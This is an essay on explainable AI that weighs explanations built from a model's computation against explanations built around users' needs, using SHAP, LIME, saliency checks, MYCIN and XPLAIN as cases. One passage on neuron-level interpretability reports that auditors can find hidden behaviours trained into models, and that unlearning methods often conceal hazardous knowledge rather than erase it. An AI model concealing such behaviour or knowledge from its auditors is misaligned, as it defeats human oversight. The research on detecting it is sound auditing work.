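# Whether explainable AI should start from the computer's model or from the user's needs

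## Explainable AI and the two starting points

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to research and tools that aim to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A loan applicant may want to know why the bank's software turned them down, and an engineer may want to know which kinds of application the software gets wrong. Almost everyone in the field accepts that such people should have an answer, but they disagree about whether to start from the computer's model or from the user's needs.

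A designer of explainable AI (XAI) can start from the computer, by putting what the system computes into words or pictures, or from people, by finding out what a given person needs to understand and then looking for that in the system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, collects definitions of XAI that differ in the same way. Some describe it as methods that reveal how a system forms its decisions, and others as an effort to improve users' understanding of AI. In easy cases, both starting points lead to the same explanation. In harder cases, an accurate account of the computation may be useless to the person who asked, and an explanation that would satisfy them may be inaccurate.

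### Trained models and why they are hard to read

A model here is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a loan application) into an output (a label, a score). Programmers write the rule connecting the two in ordinary software, whereas a machine learning system derives it from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account of deep learning, the method behind most current systems. A network consists of layers of small processing units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength called a weight. During training, the network processes many examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In an image model, the first layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may learn to combine these into faces or objects, without anyone programming these features by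 hand.

This is why a developer can print out every weight of a model and still not know what rule it follows. The weights are unlabelled, and ordinary training favours weights that give good outputs, whether or not a person could make sense of them. As of early 2026, the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", in the report's words.

Researchers now disagree about how hard neural networks are to read. They had long worried that single neurons mix unrelated jobs, and the best-known example, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have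 one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. It can be true both that most neurons are readable and that large models need many of them. If so, a designer who starts from the computer's model has more readable parts to work with than most people thought, but still has to decide which few of a great many to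 show.

That difficulty is older than neural networks, and opacity is not its only cause. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. David Gunning created and ran an XAI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, he and Aha recall that the traces from these early systems became the basis for explanation but still fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

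A developer can make a system readable from the start by using an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree or a table of points. Such a model is simple enough that a person can follow its rule. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, meaning the degree to which the model makes sense to an observer without further explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account that someone produces later for a model that was not built to be readable. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, uses the name "model induction" for one common method. The researcher treats the model as a black box, feeds it inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model to the record for people to read in place of the original.

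Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces the person who receives it. An explanation can be high in one and low in the other. DARPA's call allowed for both, since it also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a convincing appearance is poor evidence that an explanation describes the model. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues collect similar cases from AI,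 where several popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have not yet learned anything.

The usual objection to using interpretable models everywhere is that they are less accurate. DARPA's call describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees the reverse. Gunning and Aha call their graph of this trade-off "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and does not plot measurements. It is best read as an assumption that much of the field held at the time.

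### The 2019 list of open issues

*XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019), a short article in *Science Robotics*, lists four issues that the field had not settled. One was the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another was how to find abstractions that simplify an explanation, so that it can describe a big plan in big steps. Only the other two are relevant here.

Gunning and colleagues call the first of these "Starting from computers versus starting from people". They ask, "Should XAI systems tailor explanations to particular users?" and "Should they consider the knowledge that users lack?" They also ask how explanations could let users give feedback and steer what a system learns. The list is slightly lopsided, since all three questions are for a designer who has already chosen to start from the user. The only work they cite here is by Timothy Miller, a co-author of the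 article, who had argued that XAI should draw on what the social sciences know about explanation. They don't make a case for starting from the computer. One argument for doing so is that an explanation that does not come from the model's computation may describe something other than what the model did.

The people the article describes include an intelligence analyst or a judge who relies on a system's output, a developer looking for what to improve, and a policy-maker who wants to know whether the system is fair. All of them could ask about the same model and want different things. If an explanation has to fit the person, no single account of the model will serve them all, and the accounts will differ in more than wording. A designer who starts from the computer can reply that the facts about the model are the same for everybody and that only the presentation should vary. Much of the later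 argument depends on which of these views is nearer the truth.

The other issue is "Explaining competencies versus explaining decisions". Explaining a decision means showing why the system gave one particular output, while explaining a competence means describing which kinds of task the system does well or badly, and under what conditions. Gunning and colleagues begin from human experts, who show their mastery partly by reflecting on new situations. Users of an AI system, they write, need help to see what competencies it has, how to measure them, and whether it has blind spots: "are there classes of solutions it can never find?" A blind spot can also be a class of cases that the system cannot handle.

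Whether to start from the computer or from people is a separate issue from whether to explain the model's overall competence or a single decision. A designer could start from the computer and explain competence, for instance by running the model on thousands of test cases and reporting where it fails. Another could start from people and explain a single decision, by first asking the applicant what puzzles them about it. Gunning and colleagues list the two issues side by side and do not ask whether a choice on one affects the other.

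### The six questions of DARPA's programme

DARPA had already merged the two kinds of explanation. According to XAITK, the programme's toolkit site, the agency formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A user who believes every output trusts the system too much. The goal is closer to appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

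*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for teams thinking of applying, lists six questions that a user might ask a system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a decision. "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" are about the system's competence. "When can I trust you?" is mostly about competence too, although in practice a user faces it one case at a time. "How do I correct an error?" involves both, because the user must notice that a particular output was wrong and also know what to change in the system.

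The slides list these questions together, and one explainable model with one interface is supposed to answer them all. An example that Gunning and Aha later used shows why this is difficult. An ordinary system labels a picture as a cat, with a probability of 0.93. The explainable system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and points out a telling feature. The user can now say "I understand why", which seems fair, but also "I know when you'll fail", which does not obviously follow. A fox also has fur, whiskers and claws, and the user has not learned how the system does with foxes.

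DARPA's call makes the same move in passing. Its first example is an intelligence analyst who needs to understand why an algorithm has recommended some activity for further investigation, which is a question about a decision. Its second is a test operator who needs to understand why an autonomous system makes its decisions in order to decide how to use it in future missions. The operator needs to know what the system is competent to do, and the call assumes that explaining its decisions will show this. A person who has seen enough explanations of single decisions may build up a mental model, meaning their own picture of how the system works and what it will do, and that picture may include its weak points. But this is a guess about human learning that only experiments on people can test. DARPA did at least plan to examine the question, since the mental model section of its evaluation scheme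 includes both the understanding of individual decisions and the assessment of strengths and weaknesses.

The programme was just as mixed on the choice between computers and people. Its goal was the user's understanding, and Gunning and Aha insist that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people, so measuring it requires psychological experiments. But most of the work went into the machine, with eleven teams developing new models and interfaces and one studying the psychology of explanation.

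### A bank that scores its applicants

A small invented case makes these differences easier to see. A bank's model gives every applicant 20 points. It adds 30 for a high income, 20 for a long credit history, and 10 more for having both. The bank approves a loan at 50 points or more. With only two facts about each applicant, there are four possible results:

| Income | Credit history | Score | Result |
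|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 20 | Refused |
| Low | Long | 40 | Refused |
| High | Short | 50 | Approved |
| High | Long | 80 | Approved |

An applicant with a low income and a short history scores 20, and the bank refuses the loan. The model is fully interpretable, since anyone who can add can follow it. A real credit model may use far more inputs and have no such table. The toy model is useful because its workings are visible, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against them.

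The model gave the applicant the 20 points that everybody gets and added nothing. This is an exact and complete account of what the model computed, but the applicant may well find it useless.

The applicant probably needs to know what would have led to a different result. A high income alone would have been enough, because it would have brought the score to 50, while a long credit history alone would have brought it only to 40. Credit history never changes the result in this model, even though it is worth 20 or 30 points, because applicants with a high income already have 50 points and those without one cannot reach 50 however long their history is. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) makes the general point that a feature with a large effect on a model's prediction may have little influence on the decision that follows from it. If the bank tells the applicant, truthfully,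 that a short history kept their score down, the applicant may spend years building a longer one and then be refused again.

Neither answer so far explains when the model is wrong. A refusal is a mistake if the applicant would have repaid, and the points can't show whether that is the case. The table does show that the model can never approve anyone with a low income. Some of those people might be safe borrowers, such as someone with a small salary and large savings, and the model can't identify them. This is the kind of blind spot Gunning and colleagues had in mind. The bank can't tell how many such borrowers there are, because it has no repayment records for the loans it refused.

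## Starting from what the computer's model computes

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and credit history, but the bank tells its refused applicant that the problem was unstable employment. The applicant has changed jobs four times in three years and finds this easy to believe, but the explanation is false. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same example of an unfaithful explanation, which cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it.

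The case for starting from the computer is mostly a case for faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computed. It runs like this:

1. An explanation of an output must give the output's real causes.
2. Those causes lie in the model's computation.
3. So an explanation must begin with the computation.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) hold a more cautious version of premise 1 in *Position*. They write that, in most cases, an explanation that claims to reflect a model must be verifiably consistent with the model or with the part of its behaviour it explains. They don't think consistency is enough, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to give much insight.

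Another, more practical argument for starting from the model is that it helps people find errors and bias. Suppose someone at the bank adds a line to the program that takes 15 points off the score of any applicant from a certain postcode. If the bank writes its explanations by asking what applicants find reasonable, the explanations will stay the same after the change. Some may happen to be true, but nobody could use them to discover the postcode rule.

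This argument is strong, but it supports slightly less than it seems to. A regulator could find the postcode rule without reading the program, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and comparing the results. So an explanation has to depend on the model, but it doesn't have to come from inside it. "What the model computed" can mean either which outputs go with which inputs or the steps in between. Suppose a second bank looks up the four possible scores in a table, and each applicant gets the same score at both banks. It is true of both programs that a high income raises the score, but only the first bank's program adds 10 points for having both advantages.

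### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input to a model (each "feature") a number for its share in one output. It is the most popular kind of method in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about 71% reported using it, in 16 versions.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is a form of model induction that imitates the model only around one case. It runs the model on many altered copies of that case, counts the closest copies most, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum whose weights are the explanation. The bank has only four possible kinds of applicant. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is 17.5 points, plus 35 for a high income, plus 25 for a long history. This gives the refused applicant 17.5 points instead of 20, and the other three scores are also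 off by 2.5 points, because the sum treats the two effects separately and cannot include the bonus for having both. The error is small here but can be larger in a model with many such combinations.

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a 2017 method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, made them popular in machine learning. The method needs a reference case, such as an applicant with a high income and a long history who scores 80. The refused applicant scores 20, so the method divides a difference of −60 between income and history.

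The method starts with the reference applicant and changes one feature at a time until the two applicants match. If income changes first, the score falls from 80 to 40, and changing history then lowers it to 20. If history changes first, the score falls from 80 to 50, and changing income then lowers it to 20. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the method averages each feature's effect across both.

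| Order of changes | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| History first | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −35 | −25 | −60 |

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S change before feature i does. With two features, each set has a weight of one half, and income gets ½(40 − 80) + ½(20 − 50) = −35.

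Twenty features form more than a million possible sets of features, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a random sample of these sets. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs of approximate SHAP with different random seeds can produce different lists of "important" features for the same data and model.

Exact Shapley values always add up to the whole difference, so they look like a complete account. They are also faithful to the inputs and outputs, since every number in the calculation is a score that the model really gives. But the model doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with or which quantity to divide. If the comparison is with someone who has a high income and a short history, and who scores 50, income contributes −30 and history contributes nothing, because neither applicant has a long history. If the designer keeps the original reference but divides the decision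 (1 for approved, 0 for refused) instead of the score, income is assigned the whole −1 and history 0. All these numbers are correct, so someone has to choose among them, and choosing a reference means choosing the "rather than what?" of a contrastive explanation. This is a difficulty for step 3 of the argument, because the computation doesn't determine that choice.

Features that tend to go together cause another problem. To get the score of 40, the method has to run the model on a person with a low income and a long history. If hardly anyone like that exists, the explanation relies on how the model treats imaginary people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods with a checklist, tells researchers to acknowledge this problem explicitly when they use one common form of Shapley values on tables of correlated features.

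### Whether attributions depend on the model at all

For an image model, the features are pixels, and the attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look right without showing what the model computed, because ordinary edge-finding software would also pick out the bird without any access to the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes tests to detect maps that look right for this sort of reason. In the model parameter randomization test, the researcher makes a map for the trained model, replaces the model's weights with random ones, and makes the map again. Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights at once, then layer after layer in a cascade, and then single layers with the others fixed. What a model has learned is in its weights, so a map that depends on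 the model should change when the weights do. Their simplest illustration is a model that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient-based explanation measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, which here is the pair (w₁, w₂). New weights give a new explanation, so the method passes in this simple case.

Their data randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on the data the model learned from. The researcher shuffles the labels, so that a photograph of a dog may be labeled "teapot", and trains a second model on the shuffled data. That model can only memorize the random labels. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, a strong method should produce clearly different explanations for this model and for one trained on the correct labels.

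According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps from two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, even though both methods do very well on other measures of quality.

Later work has made it less clear how to judge those methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of a randomization test depends on the images used. The researchers built images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate models to recognise one or the other, so they knew which part of each image should matter. Guided backpropagation and plain backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

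Some methods' explanations still hardly change when the model does. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) put random weights into three of the last layers of VGG16, a standard image model, and compared the explanation maps from before and after. For a method called SplitLRP, the ranking of the pixels stayed practically the same, with a correlation of about 1.00. A measure of visual similarity was lower, at roughly 0.45 to 0.56, so whether a method fails the test can depend on the measure used.

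A map that passes this test may still be wrong, since it can change with the weights and highlight the wrong pixels both times. A more informative test is to intervene on the model and check whether the attribution predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP gave a rough idea of how much each feature mattered, scoring between 0.26 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It showed no significant agreement on which way a feature pushed the output, while the weights of a simple linear classifier scored 0.41.

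*Local Additive Feature Attribution* now asks researchers to report at least one randomization test, and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method whose results change little when the model's parameters change. However, in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and more than half had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented.

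### Models that are their own explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more radical conclusion in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges developers to choose interpretable models from the start. She argued that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the black box any more. If a simple model imitates a complex one correctly in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust the explanation or the complex model. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the rule that produces its output.

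The interpretable model also has to be accurate enough. Rudin denied that making a model interpretable generally makes it less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as criminal records. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS found a short rule that predicts about as well as COMPAS. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years if the person has more than three prior offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.

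A critic might reject the first half of Rudin's dilemma as it stands, because a statement can be true of a model without reproducing it. For example, "Credit history never changes the bank's decision" is exactly right but leaves out most of the model. The dilemma does apply to explanations that try to stand in for the model, as LIME's weighted sum does for cases close to the one being explained. Interpretable models are also not always feasible. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer them where they are, but point out that large language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable form.

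### Tracing a network's internal parts

For those systems, researchers can try to interpret the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal parts and what each contributes to the output. Researchers typically pick a behaviour, look for the parts that drive it, and describe what each part does. They then interfere with a part to see whether the output changes as the description implies. The bank's program allows the same experiment on a smaller scale. Deleting the line that adds 10 points for having both advantages lowers the best applicants' scores from 80 to 70 and leaves all other scores unchanged. This confirms what the line does and shows that no decision depends on it.

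It is hard to know what to count as a part of a real network. Single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity of the first in terms of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Cammarata objects that the researcher then studies an approximation and usually ignores the original, which makes the explanation less faithful. Sparse autoencoders may often be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the autoencoders' features, and used neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour.

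Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published in November 2026, clear up part of the earlier confusion, because they describe a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what makes it fire. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking program and for one about the fourth Gospel. The link between these otherwise unrelated prompts is that the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

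They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a faithful explanation of why a model gave a certain answer may be readable but very long.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. This replacement test is an unusually direct test of faithfulness, though it covers only a neuron's strong activity.

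Tigges and colleagues also report that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai objects that this count leaves out a component that is always on. When that component is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of about 8%.

The best support for the practical argument comes from models with hidden behaviours or knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training that gave it hidden behaviours helps an auditor discover those behaviours. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of these appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An explanation based on the model's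 ordinary answers could easily miss this, since those answers suggest that the knowledge is gone.

An explanation drawn from inside the model can still be unfaithful, because the tools used to look inside can also introduce errors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words, including steps of reasoning that never appear in its output. Shone and Dunlap use it to read what neurons contribute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since reported that the J-lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add enough noise to corrupt the result, and offered an improved version.

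### MYCIN's faithful traces

All these methods struggle to be faithful, so it is hard to tell from them whether faithfulness would be enough. MYCIN, an older system, is a clearer test because its explanations were faithful. Stanford researchers developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It applied hundreds of if–then rules from medical experts, and it could show the rules it had actually used to produce its advice.

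A doctor could type WHY whenever MYCIN requested a piece of information. In one consultation, the question is whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up the rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up the rule that uses this information to identify the cause of an infection. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is on corticosteroids and the only evidence is circumstantial, the cause may be E. coli (with a weight of 0.4) or one of two other bacteria.

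William Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) recalls his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student, because they left out the medical reasons for the rules. One rule involves steroids, which weaken the immune response and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection, but the program didn't include this reason. Another rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who has seen only the rule can't know when to break it, as a doctor who knows the reason can when an infection might kill the child.

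The explanations also left out strategy. MYCIN had a sensible overall plan. It first established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then looked for particular bacteria. But this plan existed only in the way its developers had ordered the conditions within the rules, so the program could not state it. At a lower level, there was no plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore often requested one fact about the patient before another because one rule had a lower number. That explanation gives the real cause, as premise 1 demands, but it teaches a student nothing about medicine.

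A defender of premise 1 can reply that MYCIN's traces explained what the program did, but the students were asking why that was good medicine. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites a related point from the computer scientist Ed Felten, that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its workings fit a legal or moral code. If this reply is right, premise 1 is true of questions about the program. But "why" can express several questions, and a designer who looks only at the program will not find out which one a user is asking.

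Even medical questions have no single complete answer. An explanation of why tetracycline blackens teeth, for example, can continue down to the chemistry of bonding. Clancey concludes that where to stop depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the student already knows. One of Clancey's programs therefore restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The rule about alcoholism then becomes understandable, because alcoholic patients have weak defences and can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

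### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

Another reply is that premise 1 is right but MYCIN's traces did not go back far enough. The tetracycline rule is in the program because somebody knew that the drug can stain children's teeth. That knowledge is an indirect cause of the program's advice, but the rule does not record it.

William Swartout built a system on roughly this idea. He was working with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its own code into English, which guaranteed that its explanations matched the code. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) gives an example. When explaining how it allowed for a patient's thyroid condition, the program reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list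 of reasons. The computer needs these bookkeeping steps, but they would probably confuse a doctor. The explanation gave only a hint that the program was about to lower the dose, which is what a doctor would want to know.

The recommended remedy was to keep a record of the reasoning behind the code. Swartout (1983) compares the usual expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In his XPLAIN system, an automatic programmer writes the advice program from two separate stores of knowledge. The domain model holds medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way. The domain principles hold general methods, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that adds to its dangers. The automatic programmer starts from the goal "administer digitalis", breaks it into smaller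 and smaller steps, and records which facts and principles led to each one.

When a doctor asks why the program requests the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN looks up the record of how the code was produced. It explains that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, that extra digitalis can too, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. Labels on the steps let it leave out the bookkeeping. If the next request is for the calcium level, it gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major portions of the digitalis program. XPLAIN answers Clancey's problem well while staying tied to the computation, because the reasons it gives are the ones used to produce the code.

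Explaining a rule by the reasons behind it depends on there being such reasons. Clancey noticed that doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or took so long to justify them that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called these justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. The difficulty is greater with a neural network, because training sets the weights and no author has a reason for each one. A developer can record the training data and the training goal, but these do not provide a medical reason for lowering a dose.

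Swartout had also listened to users. In 1979 he tried to answer questions that medical students and fellows asked aloud while running the old digitalis program. Some wanted to know how the program calculated something, which it could already explain. Others wanted a justification, which XPLAIN could later provide. But one user got stuck when the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidney function was abnormal but not getting worse, and the user could not tell that this counted as "stable". XPLAIN could not have helped, because a system can only clear up such a misunderstanding if it can represent what the user takes the word to mean.

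## Starting from what people need to understand

People who want explainable AI to start from its users base their approach on how colleagues explain things to each other. If Swartout's user, stuck on the word "stable", had asked a colleague, the colleague would have known how doctors use the word, could have guessed how a student might misread it, and would have needed only a sentence to explain it.

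In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) think that AI researchers design explanations for themselves. They compare this to Alan Cooper's complaint that software is badly designed when programmers design it for themselves, which he called "the inmates running the asylum". The people who decide what makes a good explanation of a model are usually those who understand the model best, and they are poorly placed to judge what a lay person will find useful.

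Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the full case, drawing on more than 250 social science publications. The first premise is that explaining is something one person does for another, and displaying a chain of causes is not enough. The second is that people explain things to each other in regular ways. The third is that they will expect much the same from a machine, because they tend to see human traits in it. Miller concludes that designers should begin with how people explain. MYCIN falls short on the first premise because it displayed its rules and left the student to make sense of them.

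The third premise is the least secure, because most of the research Miller reviews is about how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour. That research can suggest what users of AI will want, but can't establish it. The review also concentrates on why particular things happen, which makes it more useful for explaining a system's decisions than for explaining how competent the system is.

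### Questions with a contrast

Miller puts the most weight on the finding that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The "fact" is what happened, and the "foil" is what the person expected instead. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Mr Jones opens a window because he is hot. His being hot explains why he did not leave it shut. It doesn't explain why he did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for that too, or why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer to the window, did not open it.

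The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Miller illustrates the rule with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of small animals by five features, including legs, eyes and wings. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, it can answer that the animal has five eyes, while a beetle in this simplified scheme has two. Citing the animal's six legs would not help, because a beetle also has six. The explanation needs only one feature, while a complete account would cover all five.

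When the bank's refused applicant was compared with the best possible applicant, the Shapley values were −35 for income and −25 for credit history. An applicant who sees these figures may well conclude that a better credit history would help almost as much as a better income. The contrastive question is why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, and the answer is income. A high income alone would have raised the score to 50, which is enough for approval, while a long history alone would have raised it only to 40. The Shapley values don't show this because they leave out the approval threshold. Even an applicant who knew the threshold and added the 35 points back to their own 20 would expect a high income to give them a score of 55, which this model never produces.

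A different foil can call for a different answer. Miller cites a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who separate contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. The applicant could ask questions of all these kinds:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me? | Your income is low. |
| Why did I get 20 points when my sister, whom the bank also refused, got 40? | She has a long credit history. |
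| Why did the bank refuse me but approve my neighbour, who scored 80? | Your neighbour has a high income. |
| Why did the bank refuse me today but approve me two years ago? | Your income has fallen since then. |

The neighbour also has a long credit history, so a designer who only listed the differences between the two applicants would mention both income and credit history. To answer the person's question, the designer has to run the model on someone with a high income and a short history. The result shows that the neighbour would have got the loan without the long history.

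People often ask "Why?" and leave out the foil. Miller admits that getting it from them may be difficult or even infeasible. Reading the question as "Why did this happen rather than not happen?" doesn't help, since Lipton showed that a full answer would have to give every cause. Another option is to assume that the person has the normal case in mind. If a system diagnoses glaucoma, for example, it could compare the patient with typical people who do not have the disease. But the designer has to decide what is typical, which is much like choosing a reference case for Shapley values. If the designer guesses wrong, the explanation will be correct but won't answer the person's question.

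Some philosophers also doubt that every question has a hidden foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. Someone curious about how the bank's model works may be glad to see all the points.

### A few causes, chosen for the listener

People rarely give or expect all the causes of an event. In one story that psychologists use in experiments, a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of it has over 20 events and 30 causes. Someone explaining the crash will pick one or two of those causes.

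People tend to explain an event by what was unusual about it. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, probably because of faulty seals, but it also could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere. "Faulty seals" is the better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch and most shuttles have sound seals. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people two versions of a story in which Mr Jones dies in a car crash on his way home, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "If only". When he had taken an unusual route, people more often wished he had taken his normal one. When he had taken his normal route but left early, they more often wished he had left on time. Other experiments found that people also favour causes that somebody could have controlled.

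Irrelevant details can distort people's judgments, which is a good practical reason to leave them out. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades and told them he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. In both cases, participants who also received irrelevant details about him made less extreme predictions. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random. People seem to assume that a fact is relevant if someone mentions it. This would explain why a true remark about credit history can mislead the bank's applicant.

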